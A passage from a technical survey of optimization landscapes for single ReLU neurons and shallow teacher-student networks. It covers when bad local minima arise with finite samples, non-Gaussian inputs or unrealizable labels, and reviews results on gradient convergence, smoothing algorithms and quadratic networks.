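- If they have opposite signs, some runs ended at a bad minimum at every angle, with both students aligned to the same teacher neuron.

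With 10,000 training points, students failed with both kinds of teacher, but now slightly more often when the teacher's output weights had the same sign. Sandbrink and colleagues attribute the extra failures to out-of-bounds minima, which cannot occur with infinite Gaussian data.

However, besides changing the data, the infinite-data analysis sets the output weights to their best values at every moment instead of training them by gradient flow. Its loss formula for two neurons also has no biases. The simulated runs include biases, but these start at zero and adapt a thousand times more slowly than the weight vectors. When a neuron's bias barely changes, its activation boundary is unlikely to move past all the data, however many points there are.

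The single-neuron experiments show that the optimizer alone can make training fail. When the student's output weight started with the wrong sign, no run succeeded, whatever the starting angle. This is because gradient flow keeps o² − |w|² − b² constant for a ReLU neuron, since scaling the output weight has the same effect on the network as scaling the weight vector and bias together. These students started with o = ±0.1, |w| = 0.1 and b = 0, so the constant was zero. The output weight could then reach zero only if the weight vector and bias did too, which does not happen in finite time under gradient flow. The sign therefore never changes, even with infinite data. Choosing the best output weight at every moment removes this obstacle.

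A student with a negative output weight computes a concave function, while the teacher [v·x]₊ is convex. Averaged over Gaussian inputs, the best concave fit to this teacher is the least-squares linear fit, which the student can approach only by moving its kink further out. Under the population risk, the kink can keep moving out forever, so there is no minimum, but the student still does not learn the teacher. In a finite sample, the kink eventually passes the last data point, and the student can reach the kind of minimum that Yun and colleagues constructed.

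Sandbrink and colleagues also varied the learning rates with finite data. Training the output weights faster and the hidden biases more slowly raised the success rate, mainly because fewer neurons went out of bounds. Training the biases faster had the opposite effect. Switching from gradient flow to Adam, a widely used optimizer with momentum, did not raise the success rate.

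## Labels without a teacher and inputs that are not Gaussian

The loss can have bad local minima, however large the sample is, if either the labels do not come from a teacher or the inputs are not Gaussian. This is true even for a single neuron without a bias. With noiseless teacher labels and a large enough Gaussian sample, the only local minimum of that neuron's loss is the teacher.

### One neuron and two labels it cannot both fit

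Take a neuron with a single weight w and two data points: x = 1 with label 1, and x = −1 with label 1/2. The neuron is active on at most one of them, so no weight fits both labels. The empirical risk is

L̂(w) = ¼([w]₊ − 1)² + ¼([−w]₊ − ½)²

For positive w, the lowest point is w = 1, with risk 1/16. For negative w, it is w = −1/2, with risk 1/4. The risk at w = 0 is 5/16, which is higher than at either point, so w = −1/2 is a strict bad minimum.

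The example extends to d dimensions with one such pair of data points on each coordinate axis. Each data point then involves only one coordinate of w, so the risk is the average of the one-dimensional risk over the d coordinates. The local minima are the points where every coordinate is either 1 or −1/2. There are 2ᵈ of them from 2d data points, or 1,048,576 from 40 data points when d = 20, and only the one with every coordinate equal to 1 is global.

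Gradient descent with small steps never changes the sign of a coordinate here. If the starting signs are random, the run reaches the global minimum with probability 2⁻ᵈ. A typical run ends with about half the coordinates at −1/2 and a risk near 0.156, compared with 0.0625 at the global minimum.

The labels, not the inputs, cause these minima. If we change every label of 1/2 to 0, a teacher with all weights equal to 1 fits the data, and its weights are the only local minimum. Training can still fail, because a negative coordinate rises towards zero without crossing it.

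### What Auer, Herbster and Warmuth prove

Auer and colleagues prove a similar result for other neurons. For any n and d, they construct a dataset of n examples in d dimensions on which the error of one neuron has at least ⌊n/d⌋ᵈ local minima, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. When n = 2d, this bound is again 2ᵈ. They plot a case with 25 minima from ten examples in two dimensions.

Their theorem requires the loss to be a continuous and bounded function of the neuron's weighted sum, as it is for the squared loss of a logistic neuron. In one dimension, they add examples one at a time, each with a much larger input than the last. The loss on a new example is nearly constant except when w is close to zero. The new example therefore creates a minimum near zero, where the loss on the older examples hardly changes. It adds almost a constant around the older minima, so those minima remain, and n examples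 give n minima. Spreading the examples over d axes then multiplies the counts, as in the example above.

The theorem does not cover the squared loss of a ReLU, which is unbounded. The one-dimensional construction has no ReLU counterpart either, because a ReLU neuron with one weight has only two activation cells, w > 0 and w < 0, and at most two isolated minima, however many training examples there are. The 2ᵈ example has this maximum of two minima along every axis.

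Both constructions use specially chosen data. Auer and colleagues leave open whether natural data can also produce exponentially many minima.

They also show how to avoid the problem by changing the loss. For an increasing activation function φ, their matching loss is the integral of φ(z) − y up to the neuron's weighted sum. Its slope never decreases as the weighted sum grows, so it is convex in the weights whatever the labels are. The same formula works for a ReLU. On the two points above, the matching loss has a single minimum at w = 1/2, where the squared-loss risk is 1/8, twice that of the best weight. But with a pair on every axis, the squared-loss risk at the minimum is still 1/8, lower than the 5/32 that gradient descent on the squared loss typically reaches.

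### Which step of the noiseless proof fails

In the proof for noiseless labels, the inner product of the gradient with w − v, where v is the teacher, consists of terms (w·x − y)(w·x − v·x) that are never negative. In the two-point example, let v be the best weight, 1. For negative w, the point at x = −1 contributes (|w| − ½)(|w| + 1), which is negative when w is between −1/2 and 0. In that range, gradient descent moves w away from v.

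An earlier step of the proof relies on the labels not being negative, so random noise in the labels can break it. Jin and colleagues add Gaussian noise with variance 1 to the output of a teacher whose weight vector has length 1, which makes three eighths of the labels negative. At the weights where the neuron switches on for a data point with a negative label, the risk has a valley instead of a ridge, and that valley can contain a local minimum.

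Noise of this kind only adds a constant to the population risk, so any bad minima it causes are specific to the sample. Labels that differ systematically from the output of every possible student are a more serious problem.

### Bad minima in the population risk

Let the inputs be Gaussian in any number of dimensions, and let the labels be

y = [v·x]₊ + c[−v·x]₊,  with |v| = 1 and 0 < c < 1

This is the output of two opposite neurons, which a single student neuron cannot match. Let r be the student's length and θ its angle to v. By the pair formula, the population risk is

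L = r²/4 − (r/2π) [ (1 + c) sin θ + (π − (1 + c)θ) cos θ ] + (1 + c²)/4

Its derivative with respect to θ is (r/2π) sin θ (π − (1 + c)θ). Gradient flow therefore turns the student towards v if θ is below 180/(1 + c) degrees, and towards −v if θ is larger. The global minimum is at v, with risk c²/4, and there is a strict bad minimum at −cv, with risk 1/4.

For c = 1/2, these two risks equal those in the two-point example, and in one dimension the two risk functions are identical. The bad minimum attracts every starting point more than 120 degrees from v. Such points make up a third of random directions in two dimensions, but only about 6% in ten. The exponential number of minima in the earlier example therefore depended on placing the inputs on the axes.

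The bad minimum exists for every positive c. When c = 0, turning a student away from −v lowers the risk only in proportion to the cube of the angle. The extra part of the label raises the risk in proportion to the square of the angle, which outweighs that decrease when the angle is small enough. As c shrinks, the labels become almost realizable and the best risk approaches zero, but the risk at the bad minimum stays at 1/4, and only the range of starting directions that lead there gets smaller.

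### How hard it is to fit arbitrary labels

In *Time/Accuracy Tradeoffs for Learning a ReLU with respect to Gaussian Marginals*, Goel, Karmalkar and Klivans (2019) study one ReLU neuron with Gaussian inputs and arbitrary labels between 0 and 1. Their error is the mean squared error, which is twice the risk, and opt is the lowest error of any neuron whose weight vector has length at most 1. Under a standard hardness assumption, they prove that finding a neuron with error at most opt + ε takes time at least d^(Ω(log(1/ε))). If ε shrinks to zero as d grows, this time eventually exceeds any fixed power of d.

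The proof uses labels that depend on k unknown coordinates of the input. The label is 1 if the product of their signs is positive and 0 otherwise, with a fraction of the labels flipped at random. Finding the k coordinates is the problem of learning sparse parities with noise, which researchers believe takes time d^(Ω(k)).

Suppose we had a fast algorithm for fitting a ReLU. We could delete one input coordinate at a time and run the algorithm on the rest:

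- If the deleted coordinate is one of the k, the remaining inputs contain no information about the label, and no neuron has an error below 1/2 − 1/(4π), or 0.420.
- If it is not, a neuron that weights the k coordinates equally does slightly better. For k = 2 without flipped labels, its error is 0.341.

The difference between the two cases shrinks exponentially with k, so detecting it requires an equally small ε. This is why the exponent contains log(1/ε).

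Goel and colleagues also derive, without any hardness assumption, a lower bound for gradient descent. The bound applies when the gradients are known only to polynomial precision, and their argument does not cover stochastic gradient descent.

The problem is hard because the loss surface is flat, not because it has bad minima. The Hermite expansion of the product of k signs starts at degree k, so the product's correlation with a randomly directed neuron is of order d^(−k/2). For d = 100 and k = 6, that is about one in a million. The result also depends on the neuron having no bias. With a bias, it could output a constant 1/2, which has an error of 0.25 on these labels, lower than the 0.341 above.

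Approximate fitting is easier. Goel and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm with error O(opt^(2/3)) + ε for neurons of length 1. It sorts the examples into two classes by whether their labels exceed opt^(1/3), then uses a known algorithm to find a hyperplane that separates the classes. The neuron's weight vector is the direction perpendicular to this hyperplane. In 2019 they left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve O(opt) + ε, and such algorithms have existed since 2020.

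Gradient descent fails to match either guarantee from some starting points. In the example with two opposite neurons, opt is at most c²/2, but a student that starts close enough to the direction −v ends with an error of 1/2.

### What Gaussian inputs supply

We now return to labels from a teacher, but with inputs that are not Gaussian. Earlier results relied on the rotational symmetry of Gaussian inputs and, for networks with biases, on their unbounded support. One neuron without a bias has no bad minima if inputs occur in every direction. Any two neurons that are not exactly opposite are then active together on inputs that span the whole space.

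### One filter on Gaussian and on hard inputs

The patch network of Brutzkus and Globerson is hard to train on general inputs but not on Gaussian ones, which shows how much the input distribution can matter. With Gaussian inputs and k > 1 patches, the population risk has a local maximum at the origin, its global minimum at the teacher's filter v, and a saddle at −(k − 1)/(k − 1 + π) times v. The saddle has no direction of negative curvature, because turning the filter lowers the risk only in proportion to the cube of the angle. Theorems about escaping strict saddles therefore do not apply.

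Brutzkus and Globerson track the angle between the two filters instead. Each gradient step adds a non-negative multiple of v to a multiple of the current filter, so the angle shrinks. A filter that does not start exactly opposite v therefore never reaches the saddle. Starting from a random filter of length 1, gradient descent reaches a loss of order ε in about 1/ε² steps with high probability.

They also compared the two kinds of input. From a set of 40 elements and 760 subsets of it, they built 800 hard training examples for a filter with 80 weights. They labelled 800 Gaussian inputs with the same teacher filter. On the Gaussian data, the optimizer AdaGrad recovered the filter exactly. On the hard data, it got stuck at a loss of 0.06, not far below the loss of about 0.1 for a filter of zeros. Both datasets are finite, equally large and realizable, so the difference must come from the inputs.

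Even with Gaussian inputs, gradient descent can fail to recover the teacher's filter if the patches overlap. Brutzkus and Globerson analyse a filter with two weights that moves along the input one coordinate at a time, so neighbouring patches share a coordinate. The teacher's filter is a positive multiple of (−1, 1). If the student's first weight starts positive and its second negative, gradient descent with small steps never changes these signs, so at least a quarter of random starts never reach the teacher's filter. With four patches, the bad minimum is at about −0.85 times the teacher's filter.

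Simulations for longer filters covered more than 1,200 teachers. The estimated chance of reaching the global minimum was at least 1/17 for every teacher, so there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 50 independent starts would reach it.

### Inputs that leave gaps

Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods*, show that training one ReLU neuron can fail on simple realizable data. The inputs are d points, one on each coordinate axis at distance 1 from the origin, and the teacher's output is positive on all of them. A student that starts inactive on a point gets no gradient from it, and no other point affects that coordinate, so the student stays inactive there. This extends Bo Liu's two-point example to d dimensions.

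If the starting weights are independent, one can choose the side of each axis so that the student starts inactive on each point with probability at least 1/2. With high probability, the student stays inactive on at least a quarter of the points forever, and the risk never falls below 1/(8d), a quarter of the risk of a student that outputs zero. Yehudai and Shamir state that this happens with probability at least 1 − e^(−d/4), but Hoeffding's inequality, which they use, gives only 1 − e^(−d/8).

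More data from the same distribution does not help, since the risk here is already a population risk. The problem is the empty space between the d points, and Yehudai and Shamir note that the argument also works for smooth distributions concentrated around those points.

The flat part of the ReLU also contributes to the failure. If the slope of the activation function is always above some positive constant, as for a leaky ReLU, gradient descent with small steps converges to the teacher from any starting point. This requires only that the inputs are bounded and vary in every direction.

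### Conditions that replace Gaussian inputs

For the ordinary ReLU, Yehudai and Shamir define spread by projecting the inputs onto any plane that contains the teacher v and a student w. The density of the projected inputs must be at least β everywhere within a distance α of the origin, for some fixed positive α and β. Standard normal inputs satisfy this in every dimension, for example with α = 1 and β = 0.096.

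Their proof uses the same non-negative terms as the proof for noiseless samples. The condition guarantees enough inputs on which both neurons are active, and on these inputs the terms are squares. As long as w is not too long and not nearly opposite v, the inner product of the gradient with w − v is at least a positive multiple of |w − v|², so every small gradient descent step brings w closer to v. Besides v, the gradient can vanish only at the origin.

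If w starts closer to v than the origin is, its distance to v shrinks exponentially. A small random start meets this condition with probability close to 1/2. For Gaussian inputs, the rate at which the theorem guarantees |w − v|² will shrink is at most 0.0016 per unit of time, while the actual rate near the teacher is 1.

With rotationally symmetric inputs, the probability of success rises to nearly 1 in high dimension because the angle to the teacher never increases. With other inputs, the angle can increase. Yehudai and Shamir found this in simulations even for Gaussian inputs with a nonzero mean. They leave open whether training still succeeds with high probability in such cases.

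*When is a Convolutional Filter Easy To Learn?* (Du, Lee and Tian, 2017) gives a related condition on the matrix A, the average over all inputs of a term that equals xxᵀ when both neurons are active and zero otherwise. If A is positive definite for every student that is not exactly opposite the teacher, and the starting risk is lower than the risk at w = 0, then gradient descent converges to the teacher if it converges at all. With Gaussian inputs, any short enough start meets the second requirement unless it points exactly away from v.

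The speed depends on the smallest and largest eigenvalues of A. For rotationally symmetric inputs, these are equal only when the student and teacher point the same way, although Du and colleagues write that they are equal without stating this condition. For Gaussian inputs and an angle of 90 degrees between student and teacher, the eigenvalues are 0.091 and 0.409.

Du and colleagues extend the result to a filter whose patches may overlap, provided that the patches of each input are very similar to one another. This is the opposite of Brutzkus and Globerson's setting, where the patches are independent. Suppose each patch has length 1 and lies within an angle ρ of the average patch, and the probability that a patch lies within an angle φ of the teacher's kink is at most μφ. Their bounds then guarantee convergence from a good start if

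γ − 4(1 − cos ρ) > 18μ

where γ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix A for the average patch. For patches of length 1 with p entries, γ is at most 1/p. For a filter with 25 weights, this means that every patch must lie within about 8 degrees of the average, and that almost no patches may fall near the kink. These conditions are sufficient, and training may well succeed without them.

Du and colleagues also trained a filter on the handwritten digits of MNIST, with labels from a teacher filter. Stochastic gradient descent often reached nearly zero loss without finding the teacher's filter. They attribute this to the images lying close to a low-dimensional set on which different filters give the same outputs. In that case A is nearly singular, and failing to recover the teacher's filter barely affects prediction.

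None of these guarantees allows a bias or extends to several neurons. Vardi and colleagues point out the first limitation in earlier work. If we treat the three-point dataset with the perpendicular teacher from the previous section as the whole distribution, its bad minimum is also a bad minimum of the population risk. Spreading each point into a small enough cloud does not remove it.

The table below lists the assumptions behind the main kinds of result. All rows except the last concern the population risk of networks without biases.

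| Conclusion | Inputs | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One neuron has no bad minima | Spread in every direction | From a teacher, possibly with independent mean-zero noise |
| Training one neuron succeeds from almost every random start | Rotationally symmetric and spread | From a teacher |
| Training one filter on separate patches succeeds with high probability | Gaussian | From a teacher of the same form |
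| Two neurons have no bad minima | Rotationally symmetric | From two teacher vectors of equal length, at most 90 degrees apart |
| Matched students with six or more neurons have bad minima | Rotationally symmetric | From a teacher with perpendicular vectors of equal length |
| One neuron has a bad minimum at −cv | Rotationally symmetric | From two opposite neurons with output weights 1 and c |
| Networks with biases and trained output weights have bad minima | Any bounded set, including every finite dataset | Any that no linear function fits |

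## What does carry over from the population to a sample

If the population risk has strict bad minima, so does the empirical risk on a large sample. But the empirical risk may have them even when the population risk has none. The first claim has a short proof that does not assume Gaussian inputs or a teacher.

### Strict bad minima survive

Suppose the empirical risk L̂ and the population risk L differ by at most ν everywhere in a closed ball around w₀. Suppose also that L is more than 2ν higher on the surface of the ball than at w₀. Then for every w on the surface,

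L̂(w) ≥ L(w) − ν > L(w₀) + ν ≥ L̂(w₀)

As in Safran and Shamir's proof, the lowest point of L̂ in the ball is therefore inside it and is a local minimum.

Around a strict local minimum of L, the risk on any small enough sphere exceeds the risk at the centre by a positive margin. For a fixed ball bounded by such a sphere, ν tends to zero as the sample grows, so the empirical risk of a large sample almost certainly has a local minimum in that ball too. If a teacher fits every label, this minimum is bad as long as L exceeds ν throughout the ball.

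The proven minima with reversed neurons therefore survive, because every Hessian eigenvalue there is positive.

The proof works for any bounded region, not just a ball. For the single neuron whose labels come from two opposite neurons with output weights 1 and c = 1/2, the population risk has a bad minimum of 0.25 at −v/2. This minimum lies in the region of weight vectors of length at most 2 that are at least 120 degrees from v. The pair formula gives a risk of at least 0.2697 on the region's boundary. So if a dataset's empirical risk stays within 0.0098 of the population risk throughout the region and at v, the empirical risk also has a bad minimum in the region. At −v/2, the empirical risk has a standard error of 0.56/√m, which falls to 0.0098 at about m = 3,300 examples, but agreement across the whole region takes more examples.

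This condition is sufficient but far from necessary, since the two-point dataset of the previous section already has such a minimum. A gap between the two risks matters only if it varies across the region. A better condition therefore compares gradients. Let λ be the smallest Hessian eigenvalue at a population minimum, B a bound on the third derivative nearby, and g the largest difference between the two gradients there. At distance t from the minimum, the empirical risk has risen by at least

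λt²/2 − Bt³/6 − gt

This is Safran and Shamir's inequality, with the sampling error g in the gradient replacing their numerical error ε. The rise is positive at some distance whenever g < 3λ²/(8B). λ is 0.0047 at their six-neuron minimum and about 0.038 at twenty neurons. If the third derivatives are similar, the limit on g is about 65 times smaller for the six-neuron minimum, so it may disappear in samples where the twenty-neuron minimum remains.

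To remove the flatness that comes from rescaling neurons, Zimmermann and colleagues describe each neuron by its direction and its mass, which is the output weight times the length of the weight vector. In these coordinates, their planar three-neuron minimum is strict, so it carries over to the sample. The argument above does not cover wider students, whose minimum is flat even in these coordinates because several copies of one neuron can share its mass in any proportion. But if the three-neuron sample minimum lies inside an activation cell, splitting one of its neurons gives a bad minimum at every larger width, though its basin may be tiny.

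### Sampling can add shallow minima

Two functions can be close everywhere and still have very different numbers of minima. For example, w² and w² + 0.01 sin(200w) never differ by more than 0.01, but the second has about 64 local minima between −1 and 1.

Minima that arise this way are shallow. Suppose the population risk falls all the way along a path from w to a global minimum, and the two risks differ by at most ν on that path. At every point u of the path,

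L̂(u) ≤ L(u) + ν ≤ L(w) + ν ≤ L̂(w) + 2ν

The empirical loss along the path therefore never rises more than 2ν above its starting value. In the two-neuron problem, Li and colleagues proved that population gradient flow reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point, so almost every point has such a path. Gradient descent on the sample can still get stuck, because it only goes downhill and even a barrier of height 2ν stops it.

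### Uniform convergence for smooth activations

For smooth activation functions, closeness of the derivatives can rule out these extra minima. Mei and colleagues consider p weights confined to a ball and assume three things about the loss on a single random example:

- Its gradient has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.
- Its second derivative in any direction has tails no heavier than exponential.
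- Its Hessian changes at a limited rate as the weights move. The limit may differ between examples but must have a finite average.

If m is at least a constant times p log p, then with high probability the gradients of L and L̂ differ by at most a constant times √(p log m / m) throughout the ball, and so do their Hessians.

The critical points then match if the population risk meets one more condition. For some positive ε and η, every eigenvalue of its Hessian must be at least η away from zero wherever its gradient has norm below ε. With a large enough sample, the sample gradient has norm at least ε/2 wherever the population gradient's norm exceeds ε, so the sample risk has no critical points there. Elsewhere, the eigenvalues of the sample Hessian have the same signs as those of the population Hessian. Each population critical point therefore corresponds to exactly one sample critical point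 with the same number of downward directions, which means that minima are matched with minima and saddles with saddles.

Mei and colleagues apply this to a single neuron with a smooth increasing activation function σ, such as the logistic function. Each label is 1 with probability σ(v·x) and 0 otherwise. With a constant times d log d examples, the squared loss has a single local minimum in the ball, and gradient descent converges to it exponentially fast. This sample size is nearly optimal, since fewer than d binary labels cannot determine v. Auer and colleagues show that logistic neurons can have exponentially many local minima, but this does not contradict the result, because they choose their labels specially instead of drawing them from such a model.

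The ReLU violates the third condition because the gradient of the loss on a positively labelled example jumps at the kink. The sample Hessian therefore lacks the term that the kink contributes to the population Hessian.

A smooth approximation to the ReLU restores the condition if there is enough data. When the bend is spread over a band, the sample Hessian has a kink term, as the population Hessian does, but the term averages over only the data points inside the band. For a weight vector of length 1, a band of width 0.1 contains about 4% of Gaussian inputs, or 400 out of 10,000. The estimate of the kink term is reliable only if the band contains many more points than there are weights, so a sharper bend needs more data.

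Even then, the matching theorem would not apply to the whole two-neuron surface. The saddles on the bisector form continuous families, along which the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue, and the theorem assumes that there are no such saddles.

### What gradients alone guarantee

Foster, Sekhari and Sridharan (2018), in *Uniform Convergence of Gradients for Non-Convex Learning and Optimization*, need only the gradients to converge. They assume that the population risk satisfies a gradient domination condition,

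L(w) − min L ≤ μ |∇L(w)|^α

for some μ > 0 and some α between 1 and 2. The case α = 2 is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition mentioned earlier. A small population gradient then implies a nearly optimal risk. If the two gradients are close everywhere, any algorithm that makes the sample gradient small also reaches a low population risk. The empirical risk need not satisfy the condition itself.

For smooth single-neuron models, Mei and colleagues' bound on the gradient difference grows with the number of weights, p. Foster and colleagues' bound is of order 1/√m regardless of p, provided the lengths of the inputs and weight vectors are bounded. About 1/ε² or d/ε examples, whichever is fewer, are enough to get within ε of the lowest risk. The constants can be large. For a logistic neuron, they grow exponentially with the product of the maximum input length and the maximum weight-vector length.

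A single ReLU does not allow a dimension-free bound in the worst case. Foster and colleagues prove this for the classical perceptron's loss, [−y w·x]₊ with labels of 1 and −1, not for the squared loss. They construct datasets on which the gradients can fit random signs so well that the usual bound on the sampling error is of order √(d/m) instead of 1/√m. This happens because each data point's contribution to the gradient jumps between zero and a fixed vector.

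A margin condition avoids the dimension dependence by limiting the fraction of data points that are nearly perpendicular to w, where the neuron switches. If at most a fraction √γ of the points have a cosine with w smaller than γ in absolute value, the gradients differ by at most about m^(−1/12). This rate is very slow, since m^(−1/12) is still 0.32 for a million examples. Gaussian inputs do not satisfy a margin condition that is independent of d, because in high dimension nearly all of them are almost perpendicular to any given w. For small γ, the fraction with a cosine below γ in absolute value is about 0.8γ√d.

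For a fixed network and a growing sample, a bound that depends on d is enough to show where bad minima can be. Suppose the sample and population gradients of the squared loss differ by at most g near a local minimum w of L̂, and no student neuron is zero at w. If w lies inside an activation cell, the sample gradient is zero, so the population gradient is at most g. If w lies on a crease, some weighted average of the sample gradients in the adjacent cells is zero. Each of these gradients is within g of the population gradient at w, so the population gradient is again at most g.

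In a bounded region and away from zero neurons, every local minimum of the empirical risk on a large sample is therefore close to some critical point of the population risk. That critical point can be a saddle, because ruling this out would require the Hessians to converge, and they do not. In the two-neuron problem, the bad minima of the empirical risk must then lie near the population saddles or near points with a zero neuron.

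### Smoothing the empirical risk

Jin and colleagues avoid shallow sample minima by changing the algorithm. They assume that the population risk L is bounded and smooth, with a Hessian that changes by at most ρ per unit of distance, and that L̂ stays within ν of L. They assume nothing else about L̂, so it need not be differentiable. Their algorithm aims to find an approximate local minimum of L, a point where the gradient has norm at most ε and no Hessian eigenvalue is below −√(ρε).

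At each step the algorithm draws random shifts z from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, computes

z ( L̂(w + z) − L̂(w) ) / σ²

for each, and averages the results. The expected value is the gradient of a smoothed risk, whose value at w is the average of L̂(w + z) over all shifts. The algorithm takes a gradient step with this estimate and adds a small random perturbation, which helps it leave saddles.

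The choice of σ is a compromise. Smoothing blurs the population risk, which changes its gradient by up to about ρdσ² and its Hessian by up to about ρ√d σ. Too little smoothing leaves the sampling error in place, and this contributes up to ν/σ to the gradient and ν/σ² to the Hessian. Setting σ = √(ε/(ρd)) makes the blurring errors equal to the allowed ε and √(ρε). The sampling error in the Hessian is then small enough if

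ν ≤ √(ε³/ρ) / d

up to a constant, and the gradient condition is weaker. With ρ = 1, ε = 0.01 and d = 100, the algorithm tolerates a gap of about 10⁻⁵. The best earlier guarantee for this problem scaled as ε²/d⁸, or 10⁻²⁰.

Jin and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound. If ν exceeds this limit by more than a logarithmic factor, there are pairs of functions for which every algorithm that evaluates L̂ a polynomial number of times fails with high probability. With exponentially many evaluations, a grid search can succeed with a gap of order √(ε³/ρ), without the factor 1/d. For some gaps of that order with a larger constant, every algorithm fails.

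For ReLU networks, smoothing restores the missing curvature because shifts of size σ cross many kinks. If the sample is large enough, the narrow sample minima near a population saddle then disappear from the smoothed surface.

Jin and colleagues apply the result to one ReLU neuron with Gaussian inputs and noisy labels. They restrict the student to a region that excludes the origin, where the Hessian changes at a rate of order d and the two risks differ by about √(d/m). Putting ρ = d and ν = √(d/m) into the condition gives m ≥ d⁴/ε³, up to constants and logarithms. With that many examples, the algorithm gets from a random start to within ε of the teacher with at least constant probability. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives ten million examples. Without noise, about 50 examples are usually enough to remove every bad minimum at d = 10, so the bound probably overstates how many examples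 are needed.

### Minima that are lowest within a fixed radius

In October 2026, Zimmermann and colleagues proved a finite-sample theorem that leaves the algorithm unchanged and rules out bad minima with wide basins. It applies to students with a linear skip, under the same conditions as their skip-connection theorem, including a planar teacher. For every radius r, if the sample is sufficiently accurate, any setting of the weights whose empirical risk is the lowest within distance r has zero empirical risk.

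A sample is accurate here if its averages, after adjusting for the inputs' mean squared length, are close to the Gaussian averages for every continuous function that scales with the square of the input's length. A large sample from any rotationally symmetric distribution with finite, nonzero variance is accurate with high probability, so the inputs need not be Gaussian.

The proof is by contradiction:

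1. Suppose that for some r there are more and more accurate datasets, each with a minimum of this kind that has positive risk.
2. All these minima lie in one bounded region, so some subsequence of them converges to a point p.
3. The suitably rescaled empirical risks converge uniformly to the population risk, so p is a local minimum of the population risk.
4. By the skip-connection theorem, p fits the teacher exactly. Its empirical risk is therefore zero on every dataset.
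5. For accurate enough datasets, p is within r of the sample minimum. That minimum then has the lowest risk within distance r but a higher risk than p, which is impossible.

The fourth step holds only for noiseless teacher labels, because with noisy labels even the teacher has positive empirical risk. The proof obtains the convergent subsequence by compactness, so it gives no formula for how large the sample must be for a given r.

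The same reasoning applies to the two-neuron problem without a skip connection. Its population risk has no bad minima, and sample minima cannot be arbitrarily far from the origin once the inputs cover all directions. So in a large enough sample, every bad minimum has a lower point within distance r. The minima near population saddles have such a point because their basins are tiny.

Zimmermann and colleagues leave open whether a sample can have ordinary local minima with positive risk under the conditions of their theorem.

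### Starting near the teacher

The difference between the two Hessians matters least close to the teacher, because the kink term is proportional to the student's error. In *Learning One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks via Gradient Descent*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2018) use this region to prove that ordinary gradient descent on the empirical risk works. They study the standard problem with k neurons, linearly independent teacher vectors and possibly noisy labels.

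For perpendicular teacher vectors of length 1, their conditions simplify. The student must start within a constant times 1/k² of the teacher, measured over all weights together. The sample must contain at least about k¹⁰ d log(kd) examples if the noise is small. The squared distance to the teacher then shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a statistical error of order

k⁶ d log m / m

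The dependence on d is nearly the best possible, but the dependence on width is severe. For six neurons, k¹⁰ is about 60 million.

The bound includes a statistical error term even when the labels have no noise. This is probably a weakness of the proof, because without label noise the teacher has zero empirical risk, and inside the teacher's activation cell that risk is a convex quadratic with its minimum at the teacher.

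Gradient descent reuses the same dataset at every step, so the current weights depend on the data. Zhang and colleagues handle this by bounding the difference between the empirical and population gradients for all weights near the teacher at once. An earlier analysis needed a fresh part of the dataset for each step.

A random start is almost never close enough. Zhang and colleagues find a suitable start with a tensor method from earlier work, which estimates the teacher's directions from averages over the labelled examples. This method also needs a number of examples roughly proportional to d, but it relies on knowing that the inputs are Gaussian. Local recovery therefore does not imply that training from a random start succeeds. At matched width, such training often ends at a minimum with reversed neurons.

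*Excess Risk of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks in Teacher-Student Settings* (Akiyama and Suzuki, 2022) replaces the tensor method with noisy training. The inputs are uniform on a sphere, the teacher's output weights are 1 or −1, and the student has the same width as the teacher. In the first phase, gradient descent with added Gaussian noise minimizes a regularized loss in which no weight can exceed a fixed size. The noise lets the weights escape minima. Once every student neuron is close to a teacher neuron, a second phase of plain gradient descent refines the weight vectors. Because the empirical objective has points where it is not differentiable, Akiyama and Suzuki track its population version to show that the first phase makes progress.

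### How many examples determine a quadratic network

Replacing the ReLU by the square, z², removes the kinks and allows an exact count of the examples needed. The student's output is then

f(x) = Σᵢ (wᵢ·x)² = xᵀAx,  with A = Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ

The risk is a convex quadratic in the matrix A, and each labelled example gives one linear equation for A. Many sets of weights produce the same A, so even unlimited data determine the teacher's vectors only up to a rotation or reflection that mixes the neurons.

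Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik (2019), in *Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function*, study teachers whose weight vectors span the whole d-dimensional input space. If the inputs are drawn from a continuous distribution and there are at least d(d + 1)/2 examples, the number of independent entries in a symmetric d × d matrix, then every student that fits the data exactly computes the same function as the teacher, even if it has more neurons than the teacher. With fewer examples, some students have zero empirical risk but positive population risk.

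They also show that every critical point whose student vectors span the space has zero empirical risk. Let eₛ be the student's error on xₛ, and let M be the average of eₛxₛxₛᵀ over the sample. The gradient with respect to wᵢ is proportional to Mwᵢ. At a critical point this is zero for every i, so M = 0 if the wᵢ span the space. If A and A* are the student's and teacher's matrices, then eₛ = xₛᵀ(A − A*)xₛ. The average of eₛ² therefore equals the inner product of A − A* with M, which is zero.

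This leaves critical points whose vectors do not span the space. Gamarnik and colleagues show that, with polynomially many examples, the empirical risk at all such points is above a positive level that depends on the teacher. Gradient descent therefore reaches zero risk if it starts at a point where the risk is below that level. For teachers with random weights and more than a constant times d² neurons, they give a simple starting point that meets this condition.

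Fewer examples are enough when the teacher has k < d neurons. Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová, in *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions*, train students with at least d neurons on Gaussian inputs and predict a threshold of

d(k + 1) − k(k + 1)/2

The saving comes from the fact that A cannot have negative eigenvalues. Since the teacher's matrix has rank k, the difference A − A* has at most k negative eigenvalues. Its other d − k directions form a block that a rotation makes diagonal, which leaves d − k numbers. The rest of the symmetric matrix contributes k(d − k) + k(k + 1)/2 more, and the total is the formula above. For d = 100 it gives:

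| Teacher neurons | Examples needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 199 |
| 2 | 297 |
| 10 | 1,045 |
| 50 | 3,825 |
| 100 | 5,050 |

This count is a heuristic, and Sarao Mannelli and colleagues prove the threshold only for one teacher neuron in the limit of large d. With fewer than 2d examples, the probability that other functions also fit the data tends to one. With more than 2d, there is a positive probability that only the teacher's function fits. For teachers with more neurons, their simulations of gradient descent agree with the formula.

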